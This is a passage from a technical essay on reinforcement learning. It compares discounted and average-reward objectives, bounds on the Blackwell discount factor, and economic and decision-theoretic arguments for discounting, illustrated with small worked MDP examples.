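A fixed starting distribution breaks such ties. The start-state objective is a weighted average of state values, so for each policy it is again a ratio of polynomials in γ. If the agent can represent only finitely many policies, any two of them swap order only finitely many times as γ varies, and some policy has the highest start-state objective for every γ close enough to one. If the plant always starts in A, that policy is "always 1". Weighting states by the policy's own stationary distribution cannot break the tie, because the bias and all later terms then average to zero.

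In a multichain problem, raising γ can make the conflict worse. Suppose a controller could be in either of two halls, with no way to move between them, and receives the same observation in both. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 per step in the left hall and 0 in the right, and action 2 does the opposite. The best policy for one hall is the worst for the other, and in each hall the values of these two policies differ by 1/(1 − γ), which grows without bound as γ approaches one.

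When the difficulty is hidden information, a weaker guarantee still holds if the agent can use more memory. Rosenberg and colleagues prove this for problems with finitely many states, actions and signals. For any starting distribution and any ε > 0, some strategy comes within ε of the best possible value for every γ close enough to one. The same strategy comes within ε of the best average over the first T steps for every large enough T. It may need to use the agent's full history of actions and signals, and to randomise. If the agent gets no signals at all, as with the pump, a deterministic strategy based on the current probability of each state is enough.

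The margin applies to values multiplied by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.999, a margin of 0.01 allows a loss of 10 in the discounted sum itself, so the theorem constrains average reward but not bias. The theorem also depends on the model being finite. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an example by Lehrer and Sorin with infinitely many states, in which the best discounted value and the best T-step average approach different limits, so no strategy can be nearly optimal in both senses.

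A similar guarantee holds when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) studies robust MDPs, where a policy's score is its performance under the worst transition probabilities in a given set. Under the paper's assumptions, there is a single deterministic stationary policy that, for every margin ε > 0, is within ε of optimal once γ exceeds a threshold that depends on ε. The proof finds a suitable policy for each margin, and because there are only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, one of them must work for all margins.

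The agent may not need its full history to get close to optimal. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) considers absorbing games, in which some combinations of the players' actions fix the payoff forever. In one class of these games, strategies without memory of past play sometimes cannot stay within a given margin of optimal for all γ near one, but a controller with two internal states always can. The controller draws its actions from one fixed probability distribution for a random length of time, then switches permanently to another.

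The same design works for the pump. A controller that keeps resetting, with a 1% chance after each reset of switching permanently to running, earns an average of about 0.99. Optimizing the switching probability for γ = 0.999 instead gives this kind of controller a value of about 0.94 per step. The value is 0.91 for a controller without memory and 0.99 for an operator who can count.

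## How close to one the discount factor must be

The practical defence of discounting is that solving the discounted problem with γ close to one gives the policy with the highest average reward. In a finite MDP with a full table, some γ below one always works, because a Blackwell-optimal policy exists and is also average-optimal. How close to one γ must be depends on the rewards. In the warehouse example, the agent signs contract B, which has the better long-run pay, once its effective horizon exceeds 11 days. If contract A paid ten million on signing instead of 10, the horizon would have to exceed ten million and one days, or about 27,000 years.

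### Two thresholds

The classical definition of Blackwell optimality gives each Blackwell-optimal policy its own threshold, the smallest discount factor from which that policy stays optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that this threshold is not quite enough. Above it, some other policy may tie with the Blackwell-optimal one, and a solver may return the other policy. They therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as

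γ_bw = the smallest γ such that, at every γ′ between γ and 1, the discounted-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones.

In their example, an agent chooses once among three actions and soon reaches a state where every reward is zero from then on. The discounted values of the actions are 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is best up to γ = 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again from 1/2 onwards. The classical threshold is therefore 1/2, but the third action ties with the first at γ = 3/4, so the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4.

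The two thresholds can differ only because of isolated ties like this one. If two policies tied throughout an interval, they would tie at every discount factor, and both would be Blackwell-optimal. An engineer who chose a discount factor of 0.7 or 0.8 would get the first action. A tie at a single point matters mainly for proofs and for solvers that are only roughly accurate near that point. In this example the tie does not affect average reward, because all three actions have an average of 0.

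The best policy can change back and forth as γ rises, which is a more practical worry. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any even number of points between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with just two policies whose best policy switches at exactly those points. So an engineer who gets the same policy at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 can't conclude that it is Blackwell-optimal.

### A bound from the roots of polynomials

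The warehouse example shows that no single γ works for every task, since a larger signing bonus always pushes the threshold higher. A general bound must therefore depend on the numbers in the task. Grand-Clément and Petrik assume that all rewards and transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator, and argue as follows:

1. As in the existence proof, two policies can change order only at a root of a polynomial in γ. Fractional data make it possible to choose one with integer coefficients.
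2. This polynomial also has a root at γ = 1.
3. Two different roots of an integer polynomial cannot be arbitrarily close together. A theorem by Rump from 1979 gives a minimum distance of 1/[2N^(N/2+2) · (L+1)^N], where N is the degree and L is the sum of the sizes of the coefficients.
4. The last change of order is therefore at least this far below 1.

With S states, N is 2S − 1, and L has a limit that depends on S, the rewards and the common denominator. The bound covers every finite MDP with fractional data, including multichain ones, but it is enormous even for tiny tasks. For a two-state data-centre task in which every probability is a whole number of tenths and every reward is −1, 0 or 1, the formula gives an effective horizon of about 2.5 × 10^22 minutes. A computer that stores the corresponding γ in double precision would round it to exactly 1.

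Allamigeon and colleagues obtain far smaller bounds by changing two steps. First, they compare only pairs of policies that differ in a single state. This is enough because a policy that no single-state change can improve is optimal. Second, they write the polynomials in terms of the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, so the question becomes how close a root can be to 0.

Cauchy gave a simple lower bound on the positive roots of a polynomial in ρ with integer coefficients. After dividing by a power of ρ if necessary, the constant term is a nonzero integer, so its size is at least 1. Every other term shrinks with ρ, so the constant term outweighs the rest near ρ = 0. If no coefficient is larger than K in size, there is no positive root below 1/(2K). For the two warehouse contracts, the polynomial is 10ρ − 1, so K = 10 and there is no positive root below 0.05. Its root is at ρ = 0.1, or γ = 10/11.

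Let n be the number of states, W the largest size of any reward, with all rewards integers, and M the common denominator of the transition probabilities. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal once 1/ρ exceeds

4W · M^(n−1) · C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The effective horizon is 1/ρ plus 1. For the two-state task above, the formula gives 4 × 1 × 10 × 3 = 120, so any horizon longer than 121 minutes is enough. The theorem covers every finite MDP with data of this kind, as well as games in which two players with opposed interests control different states.

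### Tasks that need an exponential horizon

The factor M^(n−1) grows exponentially with the number of states, and a better proof can't remove it. For every n, M and W, Allamigeon and colleagues construct a task in which 1/ρ must be at least (2W − 1) · M^(n−1).

With M = 2, W = 1 and 21 states, the task amounts to a gamble on coin tosses. The agent can stay at home for a reward of 0, or start a run of tosses for a reward of −1. A tail sends it home again, but after 20 heads in a row it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. Always gambling has an average reward of 1, because the agent eventually succeeds, while staying at home has an average reward of 0. But each attempt has only a 1 in 2^20 chance of success, and the discounted value of success is roughly the effective horizon. A discounted agent therefore gambles only if its horizon exceeds about 1.05 million steps. Each extra state doubles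 this threshold. With 61 states and one step per second, the horizon would have to be longer than the age of the universe.

For the 21-state gamble, the general upper bound is about 3 trillion, which is far from exact, although its factor of M^(n−1) is right. An engineer who wants only the highest average can use a smaller bound from the same work. This bound depends on how many separate sets of recurring states can be reached, and is about 6.5 billion here. It must still contain M^(n−1) because the two policies in the gamble have different averages.

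The discounted agent's choice to stay at home can be reasonable. A gambler needs 2.1 million steps on average to win and loses about 1.05 million in reward along the way, so someone who will run the agent for 100,000 steps should prefer it to stay. Staying is a problem for someone who wants the highest average reward and hopes that a conventional γ such as 0.99 will produce it.

A long horizon is a problem for some methods but not others. Allamigeon and colleagues cite sampling methods whose complexity grows with the cube of the effective horizon, which would be about 10^18 for the 21-state gamble. With a full model, a planner can use linear programming, whose running time depends on the number of digits in γ rather than on the horizon. Grand-Clément and Petrik use this to compute Blackwell-optimal policies in polynomial time, but they note that linear programming can also find an average-optimal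 policy directly. A planner with a full model therefore doesn't need a γ near one to maximise average reward, and such a γ may be impractical for a learner without a model.

### When nothing is random

The coin-tossing argument fails if every action has only one possible result, because M is then 1. Allamigeon and colleagues prove separate bounds for these deterministic tasks.

| Transitions | Goal | Value of 1/ρ that is always enough | Value that some tasks need |
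|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Blackwell-optimal | 4W · M^(n−1) · C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋) | (2W − 1) · M^(n−1) |
| Deterministic | Blackwell-optimal | exp(c · √n · log n), for fixed W | W · exp(c′ · (n log n)^(1/3)) |
| Deterministic | Average-optimal | 4W · C(n+1, 3), for n ≥ 4 | – |

Here c and c′ are fixed positive constants. The horizon in the last row grows only as the cube of n, the number of states. With 100 states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, maximizing discounted return with a horizon of about 667,000 steps always gives the highest average reward. Blackwell optimality requires a horizon that grows faster than any power of n in some deterministic tasks. The extra length is needed only to separate policies with the same average reward.

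Allamigeon and colleagues' improvement on Veinott's result also holds only for deterministic tasks. With random transitions, their method gives a level of order n in Veinott's hierarchy of criteria, which is no better than his result.

### Settling for nearly the highest average

Exact optimality often requires a long horizon only because of differences in average reward that few people would care about. Suppose warehouse contract B paid 1.001 a day instead of 2. The agent would then sign B only if its horizon exceeded 10,001 days, but an agent with a shorter horizon would lose only 0.001 a day by signing A.

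Suppose an engineer will accept any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. Let J be the best average, and assume it is the same from every starting state. Let H be the spread of the optimal bias, meaning the gap between its highest and lowest values over all states. The discounted rewards of the average-optimal policy can fall behind a steady J by at most H in total, so its discounted value is at least J/(1 − γ) − H from every state. A discounted-optimal policy does at least as well from every state. Now average the discounted values of this second policy over the states it visits in the long run, and multiply by 1 − γ. By the averaging identity, the result is its average reward g, so

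g ≥ (1 − γ) · [ J/(1 − γ) − H ] = J − (1 − γ)H.

The loss is at most H divided by the effective horizon, so a horizon of H/ε keeps the loss to at most ε. With H = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is 1,000 steps, or γ = 0.999. The formula doesn't depend directly on the number of states or the denominators of the probabilities.

The solver does not have to be exact either. If its policy falls short of the best discounted value by at most δ in every state, the loss in average reward is at most (1 − γ)(H + δ). Dewanto and Gallagher report a related 2021 lemma by Jin and Sidford that allows a solver error of up to ε/(3(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.01, that error is about 3.3 and accounts for a third of the permitted loss.

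H can be very large. In the 21-state gamble it is about 3.1 million, the sum of 2.1 million steps without the prize and 1.05 million in payments. The approximate guarantee is therefore useful in tasks where a good policy recovers quickly from a bad state, but much less useful when recovery takes millions of steps.

The formula also requires the assumption about J, which fails in the original warehouse because a controller that has signed A can never earn more than 1 a day. The optimal bias there has a spread of 2, so at γ = 0.9 the formula would give a loss of at most 0.2 a day, but the discounted agent signs A and loses 1 a day.

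The argument also requires a policy that is at least as good as the average-optimal one in every state, which a restricted agent may not have. In the plant with a commissioning minute, π* has a bias spread of 0.9, so at γ = 0.9 the formula would limit the loss to 0.09 a minute. But under the start-state objective, the best restricted controller at that γ is "always 1", which loses 0.1 a minute. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for agents that use function approximation, the setting in which Naik and colleagues raise their objection.

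### Measured thresholds

Ordinary tasks can have a much lower threshold than the worst cases. Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning with various discount factors on a 25-by-25 grid, where the agent's moves sometimes go in an unintended direction. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, after which it starts again, and −1 for every other move. They estimated the threshold at about 0.83, which is an effective horizon of about six steps. The general bound on the effective horizon for a task with this many states has hundreds of digits.

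Their figure uses the classical threshold for a single grid, which they found by experiment rather than by solving for it exactly. They also measured the threshold in three other families of tasks: a queue with limited servers, a chain of states and a ring-shaped grid known as a torus. It varied with the number of states in the first two and with a constant in the reward function in the third, and neither relationship followed a simple pattern. A discount factor that works on a small version of a task may therefore fail on a larger one, or after someone rescales part of the reward.

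Choosing a much higher γ to be safe slows learning. Dewanto and Gallagher also note that if γ is extremely close to one, rounding can hide the small differences that separate a Blackwell-optimal policy from others with the same average reward. They therefore recommend a γ above the threshold but below a ceiling that depends on the computer and the program. They cite 2016 work by Jiang and colleagues showing that, below the threshold, raising γ does not always reduce the loss from setting it too low.

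### Can a learning agent find the threshold?

Dewanto and Gallagher say the threshold is difficult to determine even when the transition probabilities and rewards are known. It is harder still for an agent that has to learn them, because the exact threshold can depend on differences too small for the agent to measure.

Suppose contract B pays a noisy amount each day with an unknown mean of 1 + δ, while A still pays 10 on signing and 1 a day afterwards. If δ is positive, the agent needs a horizon of more than 1 + 10/δ days to prefer B. An agent that estimates δ as zero from a large sample might announce that a horizon of a million days is enough. But a true δ of 0.000001 would fit the same data almost equally well, and would require more than ten million days. As with the closing firm's prices, no finite sample can rule out every positive δ, so the agent can't be certain that any horizon it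 announces is long enough.

The general bounds don't solve this problem, because they require the denominator M. Allamigeon and colleagues note that estimating the probabilities from observed frequencies naturally gives a denominator. If the agent has tried every action 1,000 times in each state, M is 1,000. But the bound then applies to the estimated model, which may have a different threshold from the real task. The bound also gets worse as the agent collects more data. For two states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the bound on 1/ρ is 12,000 after 1,000 trials of each action and 120,000 after 10,000.

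Aiming for a loss of at most ε is more realistic, since the agent then needs only an upper limit on H. Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, observe that H is usually unknown and hard to estimate. Their version of Q-learning changes the discount factor on a schedule during learning, and they prove guarantees for it in weakly communicating MDPs. In these MDPs, the agent can travel between any two states in one group and eventually leaves all other states for good whatever it does, so the best average reward is the same from every state.

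These guarantees require many samples. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Jiao and colleagues need (H/ε)³ samples per state and action to estimate the best average reward, and (H/ε)⁵ to find a policy within ε of it. With H = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ samples. A more complicated 2025 method by Lee and colleagues, which Jiao and colleagues use for comparison, needs about (H/ε)², or 10⁶, to find such a policy. All these results assume a simulator that can sample any action in any state on request, which an agent in a real continuing task does not have. The number of samples also depends on H, so someone who doesn't know H cannot tell from the formula when the agent has collected enough.

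## Discounting as a real preference over time

Sometimes people want discounted reward, and then it makes no sense to push γ towards one to reach the highest average reward. Dewanto and Gallagher list two ways γ can be part of a task: rewards may be worth less when they come later, or the task may end at a random time. Economists have also defended discounting by deriving it from general conditions on preferences.

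### Interest and inflation

Anyone who can earn interest at a rate of i per step can turn 1 today into (1 + i)^t after t steps. A payment of 1 that arrives in t steps is therefore worth 1/(1 + i)^t today, which is discounting with γ = 1/(1 + i).

This kind of discounting doesn't require impatience. At γ = 0.9, which corresponds to an interest rate of 11.1% a day, warehouse contract A (10 on signing, then 1 a day) is worth more than contract B (2 a day). An owner who signs A can deposit the 10 and draw 1.11 a day in interest, for a total income of 2.11 a day. That is more than B pays, so even an owner who cares only about long-run average income should sign A. B had the higher average reward earlier because the model left out the bank. Interest is part of the environment, and a modeller can represent it either by discounting or by adding the account to the model.

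The argument covers only rewards that someone can lend or invest. A data centre operator, for example, cannot invest a minute of cool temperatures to get more such minutes later. Inflation is a reason to discount rewards stated in cash, but a modeller who has already converted them to constant prices would count inflation twice by also discounting for it.

Realistic interest rates also give values of γ much closer to one than engineers normally use. For a controller that acts once a minute, an interest rate of 5% a year corresponds to γ ≈ 0.99999991, an effective horizon of about 20 years. With γ = 0.99 per minute, a reward one year away is worth about 10⁻²²⁹⁴ of its undiscounted value, which implies an interest rate far higher than any lender charges.

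Pitis (2019) notes in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that a discount factor depends on the length of a time step, for the same reason that annual interest rates are larger than monthly ones. This suggests a way to test whether a discount factor is a real preference. Suppose a controller acts once a minute with γ = 0.99. If that is a real preference, an engineer who speeds the controller up to one action a second should raise γ to about 0.99983 to keep the same discount per minute. If the engineer leaves γ at 0.99, they are either treating it as a setting of the algorithm or changing the goal by accident.

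People may also prefer earlier rewards even when no bank is involved. Dewanto and Gallagher cite Paul Samuelson's 1937 work for the economic use of time preference. Samuelson assumed that a person maximises a discounted sum of satisfaction, so that he could infer from the person's spending over time how satisfaction varies with income. He called the assumption arbitrary and warned against drawing conclusions about welfare from it. His model therefore gives no reason to think anyone ought to discount. Pitis cites a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, which concluded that the discounted model "has little empirical support" as a description of behaviour.

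A designer can still ask the people an agent serves what they want. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages type 2 diabetes, where the right γ depends on the patient. A patient might want aggressive short-term control of blood sugar before an important event and a more conservative approach at other times. Here γ is clearly part of the goal, but the patient's preference changes over time, so no single γ describes it.

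### Random endings

Suppose that after every step, whatever the agent has done, the process ends with probability 1 − γ. Let T be the number of rewards the agent collects before the end. As in a run between restarts, the agent survives to collect the reward t steps away with probability γ to the power t, so the expected total is

E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r at step T−1 ] = Σ Pr(T > t) · E[rₜ] = Σ γ^t E[rₜ] = Vγ(π, s),

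where E[rₜ] is the expected reward at step t in the process without the random end. Dewanto and Gallagher give the examples of someone shutting down a robot, an engine failing because of the weather, and the death of a living thing.

A designer who values every reward equally, as long as the agent survives to collect it, should therefore maximise discounted return. This is the clearest case for putting γ in the goal, because it requires no preference for earlier rewards. Strictly, though, the task is no longer continuing, because it ends with probability one, after 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. Its undiscounted sum of rewards also has a finite expectation. The distinction hardly matters for a long-lived machine, but γ must again be very close to one. A controller that acts once a minute and lasts ten years on average needs γ ≈ 0.9999998.

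The derivation fails if the agent's behaviour affects the risk, as Dewanto and Gallagher warn. Suppose a Mars rover can drive fast, for a reward of 2 a step and a 10% chance of destroying itself after each step, or slowly, for a reward of 1 and a 1% chance. The expected totals are 2/0.1 = 20 for driving fast and 1/0.01 = 100 for driving slowly. But if the designer leaves the crashes out of the model and applies the same γ to both, driving fast is worth 2/(1 − γ) and driving slowly 1/(1 − γ), so driving fast looks better at every γ. The designer can fix this by discounting each step by its own chance of survival, 0.9 or 0.99, or by adding a "destroyed" state in which every reward is zero.

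A constant risk of unknown size also can't be represented by a single γ. If the chance of ending is either 10% or 1% a step, and both are equally likely, the chance of surviving the first step is 94.5%. An agent that is still running after 50 steps is probably facing the lower risk, so its chance of surviving the next step is about 98.9%. The right discount therefore gets weaker as time passes. A fixed end date doesn't match a single γ either, because rewards count fully until that date and not at all afterwards.

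### What Koopmans's conditions imply

Pitis credits Tjalling Koopmans's 1960 paper with the first derivation of discounted sums from axioms about preferences. Koopmans considered preferences between endless streams of outcomes. Two of his conditions matter most here:

- **Sensitivity:** changing the first outcome can make a stream better or worse.
- **Stationarity:** if two streams begin with the same outcome, removing it and moving everything else one step earlier does not change which stream is better.

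He also assumed that a continuous numerical score ranks the streams, that a best and a worst stream exist, and that people can judge the first outcome separately from the rest. He proved that such a preference must be impatient, at least for some streams. A stronger independence condition gives the discounted sum.

A simplified version shows how the conditions lead to discounting. Suppose the score of a stream is a weighted sum, w₀r₀ + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, and is finite for every stream of bounded rewards. If two streams have the same first reward, stationarity requires the weights w₁, w₂, … to rank their remaining rewards in the same order as w₀, w₁, … would. Two weighted sums rank all streams in the same order only if one set of weights is a positive multiple of the other, so each weight is the previous one times a positive constant γ. Sensitivity implies that w₀ is not zero. A reward of 1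 forever then scores w₀(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is finite only if γ is below one.

This argument derives impatience, rather than assuming it, from requiring a finite score and letting the first reward count. Average reward also satisfies stationarity, since removing a first reward that two streams share changes neither stream's average, but it fails sensitivity. Anyone who prefers average reward has to reject sensitivity and accept that the closing firm does equally well by selling its machines or giving them away.

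Hyperbolic discounting violates stationarity instead. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) considers weights of 1/(1 + t), under which a one-step delay halves the value of an immediate reward but reduces the value of a reward nine steps away by only an eleventh. Someone with these weights would take $1 now over $1.10 one step later, but would wait for the $1.10 if both payments were delayed by another 365 steps.

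Koopmans's conditions support the geometric form of discounting but do not determine γ, because every value strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies them. Choosing 0.9 rather than 0.99 therefore needs a separate justification.

### Treating every time alike

Frank Ramsey rejected pure time preference, which means valuing a reward less only because it comes later. In his 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, he held that discounting later enjoyments is ethically indefensible and comes from a weak imagination. His objection doesn't apply to discounting for interest or for the risk that the process will end, since neither treats lateness itself as a reason to value a reward less. Schwartz took a similar position in reinforcement learning when he denied that researchers discount because they want to.

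Ramsey still needed a way to compare endless streams of enjoyment. He assumed a highest attainable level, which he called bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. The bias of a policy is similar because it also adds up differences from a constant rate. So someone who agrees with Ramsey can compare policies by their bias as well as their average reward.

Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that equal treatment of all times has a price. No ranking of endless streams of bounded rewards can satisfy all three of these conditions:

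1. Reordering finitely many rewards makes a stream neither better nor worse.
2. Raising one reward and lowering none makes a stream better.
3. The ranking is continuous. If a series of streams, each at least as good as X, gets so close to Y that the largest difference on any day shrinks to zero, then Y is at least as good as X.

An example shows the conflict. Suppose that from the second day on, streams X and Y both run through every fraction between 0 and 1: 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. X has 1 on the first day and Y has 0, so X is better by the second condition. Now suppose X is reordered so that the 1 moves to the day that had 0.99, the 0.99 moves to the day that had 0.98, and so on, until the 0.01 moves to the first day. By the first condition, the reordered stream is as good as X, yet it differs from Y by at most 0.01 on any day. Smaller steps, such as a thousandth or a millionth,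 can bring it as close to Y as desired, so by the third condition Y is at least as good as X, which contradicts X being better.

Each of the main criteria gives up a different condition.

| Criterion | Treats all times equally | Counts every improvement | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average reward, with ties broken by bias | Yes | Yes | No |

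The last criterion is discontinuous because it ranks a reward of ε a day above a single reward of 1 for every ε > 0, but ranks a reward of zero a day below it. In a finite tabular MDP, a policy that is best by this criterion always exists. Diamond's theorem therefore doesn't force anyone to discount, since someone who rejects time preference can accept the discontinuity instead.

### Preferences under uncertainty

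Koopmans and Diamond compared streams whose rewards are certain, whereas an agent usually chooses between gambles. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) covers this case by treating a goal as a preference between lotteries over finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The hypothesis in the title is Sutton's claim that every goal can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal.

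Their first four axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory:

1. The preference compares every pair of lotteries.
2. It contains no cycles.
3. It stays the same when both lotteries are mixed with a third in equal proportion.
4. If one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.

These axioms give each history a utility u. The fifth axiom concerns time. Write t·A for history A with one extra transition t placed before it. For each t there must be a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for any A and B, the following two gambles are equally good:

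- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

In terms of utility, this means that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [ u(A) − u(B) ].

Placing t before A and B multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t). Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4, and t brings no reward but has γ(t) = 0.5. Then t·A is worth 5 and t·B is worth 2, so the difference falls from 6 to 3. The first gamble gives t·A with probability 2/3 and B otherwise, and the second gives t·B with probability 2/3 and A otherwise. Both have an expected utility of 14/3.

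If B is the empty history, with a utility of zero, the equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A),

where r(t) is the utility of t on its own. This is the recursion behind every discounted sum. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when such a reward r and discount γ exist. The preference determines the discount, so an engineer can't adjust it freely. In principle, one could even measure it. If two identical cool minutes in a row are worth 1.9 times as much as one, then γ = 0.9 for that transition. The paper includes an algorithm that constructs both functions from comparisons.

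Under the axioms, the discount can differ between transitions, so they allow for the rover's two survival rates but do not imply the single fixed γ of standard reinforcement learning. To get a fixed γ, *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) replaces the fifth axiom with a version that has one discount for all transitions.

Pitis had earlier derived a still more general form from seven axioms. His discount depends on the state and action, and may exceed one at some steps as long as later outcomes eventually lose their influence. In his example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths and can jump down to a lower path but never climb back up. He assigns plausible utilities to several routes and shows that no three-state MDP with a fixed γ can reproduce them.

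### Whether the axioms cover average reward

Bowling and colleagues say that their framework includes the average-reward setting, where γ(t) = 1 for every transition. They count one policy as at least as good as another if its expected total reward over the first n steps is at least as large for every n beyond some point. They prove that a policy with a higher average reward eventually has a larger expected total and keeps it from then on. If the averages are equal, the same is true of the policy with the higher bias, provided that the sums that define the bias converge.

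Under this rule, a policy with a higher average reward always ranks first, but policies with equal averages can also rank differently. For example, selling the closing firm's machines ranks above giving them away because its total reward stays ahead by 2, even though both plans have an average of zero. Someone who cared only about average reward would be indifferent between the two plans, and this rule can't represent that indifference.

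The rule can also leave policies unranked. Suppose one policy earns 1 every day, while another earns 0.5 on the first day and then 2 and 0 on alternate days. Both average 1 a day. The second policy's total is behind by 0.5 after the first day, ahead by 0.5 after the second, and continues to alternate, so neither total stays ahead. The preference compares every pair of lotteries over finite histories, but the rule for endless policies gives only a partial order. Naik and colleagues object to discounting because it also gives only a partial order. Veinott's criterion, which averages the differences over time, would rank these two policies as equal.

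### Whose present counts

Suppose the owner of the plant that alternates between A and B really values each minute half as much as the one before. Then γ is 0.5, and engineers should not change it. With a full table, one policy is best from both states. But if the controller can't tell A from B, the policy the owner prefers changes every minute, from "always 1" when the plant is in A to "always 2" when it is in B.

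Pitis reaches the same conclusion from decision theory. He points out that preferences between policies alone would depend on the agent's state, and gives an example with two disconnected groups of states, where the preference between two policies reverses from one group to the other. He therefore defines preferences over state-policy pairs. Bowling and colleagues score each policy from the beginning of its history, so with a constant γ below one they are using the start-state objective, which ranks policies entirely by the owner's preferences on the first day.

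An endless task has endlessly many later days, and it isn't obvious why the first should decide. Imagine that the designer consults the owner at every minute and gives the owner's preference k minutes after installation a weight of δ^k. The total weight on the reward at minute t is then

δ^t + δ^(t−1) · γ + δ^(t−2) · γ² + … + γ^t.

At δ = 0, only the first owner counts, which gives the start-state objective. As δ approaches 1, all the owners count almost equally and the ranking approaches that of average reward, which is another form of the averaging identity.

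For the plant with γ = 0.5 and a start in A, the first owner's favourite policy, "always 1", scores higher only when δ is below 1/4, meaning that the owner one minute later counts for less than a quarter as much as the first. The owner's time preference alone doesn't settle the choice of policy, because the designer must also choose δ, and neither Koopmans's conditions nor the five axioms determine it.

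Some tasks have a particular moment from which value should be measured. An investor who pays for a plant once, by comparing its price with its future income, cares about its discounted value on the day of purchase. A designer who wants to maximise the expected total reward before a random breakdown measures that total from installation. In both cases the start-state objective is reasonable, even for a restricted controller. The case for this objective is weakest for a service with changing users and no purchase date, where rewards can't earn interest and there is no reason to favour the earliest users.

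### When γ cannot be swapped for another value

Another result in Pitis's paper shows why a real time preference matters more to a restricted agent than to one with a full table. Given the true utilities U* of optimal behaviour, he defines a new reward for any chosen γ:

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ · E[ U*(s′) ],

where U*(s, a) is the utility of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. The new problem has the same optimal policy, with the same values, as the original. Pitis warns, however, that it may reverse the order of policies that are not optimal.

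The plant with states A and B shows such a reversal. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.5 and the plant starts in A. If an engineer applies the formula in order to use γ = 0.9, the rewards for actions 1 and 2 become −0.07 and −1.07 in A, and −0.93 and 0.57 in B.

| Policy, starting in A | True value, γ = 0.5 | Value with new rewards, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 in A, action 2 in B | 2.33 | 2.33 |
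| Always action 1 | 1.33 | −4.77 |
| Always action 2 | 1.00 | −2.93 |

An agent that can tell the states apart finds the same best policy in either problem, but a restricted agent would pick "always 1" in the true problem and "always 2" in the new one. With a full table, one cannot infer the owner's γ from the optimal policy alone. Under function approximation, replacing a real γ with a convenient one can produce the wrong policy even when the engineer adjusts the rewards to compensate.

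### Part of the goal, or a setting

Lee (2026) writes in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that the discount factor is "part of the objective", whereas Sutton and Barto treat it as a parameter of the algorithm. Lee's lecture notes are a weak source because, according to their preface, a GPT model did much of the drafting, but they introduce the subject in a common way.

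The two texts address different questions. Lee defines the return of a continuing task, and once γ is in that definition, it is part of the objective. The notes justify discounting by saying that it makes the infinite sum converge and reduces the influence of distant rewards. Neither reason explains why a robot's owner would prefer earlier rewards. Sutton and Barto consider continuing tasks that need function approximation. Their claim is plausible where nobody has a time preference, but it is wrong for an investor with a known interest rate, whose restricted controller should change when the rate does.

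The difference also reflects a division of labour between economics and engineering. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that economists put most of their effort into specifying and estimating the objective, while engineers usually take it as given and ask how to compute a good policy. An economist estimates γ from people's choices to learn about those people, whereas an engineer who tries several values and keeps the one that trains best learns about the algorithm.

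*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on episodic tasks, describes how the two uses of γ get mixed up. It argues that γ should ideally come from the task, since a discounted agent has a reason to reach its goal quickly and an undiscounted one may not. In deep reinforcement learning, however, a γ below one generally makes performance much more stable, even when the objective includes no discounting, so researchers set or learn γ to get that stability.

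## Where average reward fails as an objective

Naik and colleagues reject discounting because it gives each policy a list of values instead of one number. Average reward can do the same when the environment has a part that the agent cannot leave.

### When the starting state fixes the average

Suppose the A and B plant no longer alternates but stays in whichever state it starts in. The controller still can't tell the states apart, and the rewards are unchanged. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, while action 2 gives 0 in A and 1.5 in B.

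| Policy | Average reward from A | Average reward from B |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each action half the time | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

As with the two unconnected halls, no policy here dominates another, and discounting leaves the same pairs unranked at every γ.

A starting distribution again lets us rank the two policies. If the plant starts in A with probability w, "always 1" scores w and "always 2" scores 1.5(1 − w), so "always 1" is better when w is above 0.6. Naik and colleagues object to weighting start states because the agent may soon leave them. But in this plant the starting state determines every later reward, so comparing the two policies requires specifying how likely each start is.

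### When the claim of a well-defined objective holds

Naik and colleagues say that a policy has a stationary distribution under "mild conditions", and that under additional conditions the agent's long-run distribution is the same from every start. In a finite MDP, every policy has at least one stationary distribution. The looped plant has infinitely many, because any split of probability between A and B stays the same from one step to the next, so the agent's long-run distribution depends on where it starts.

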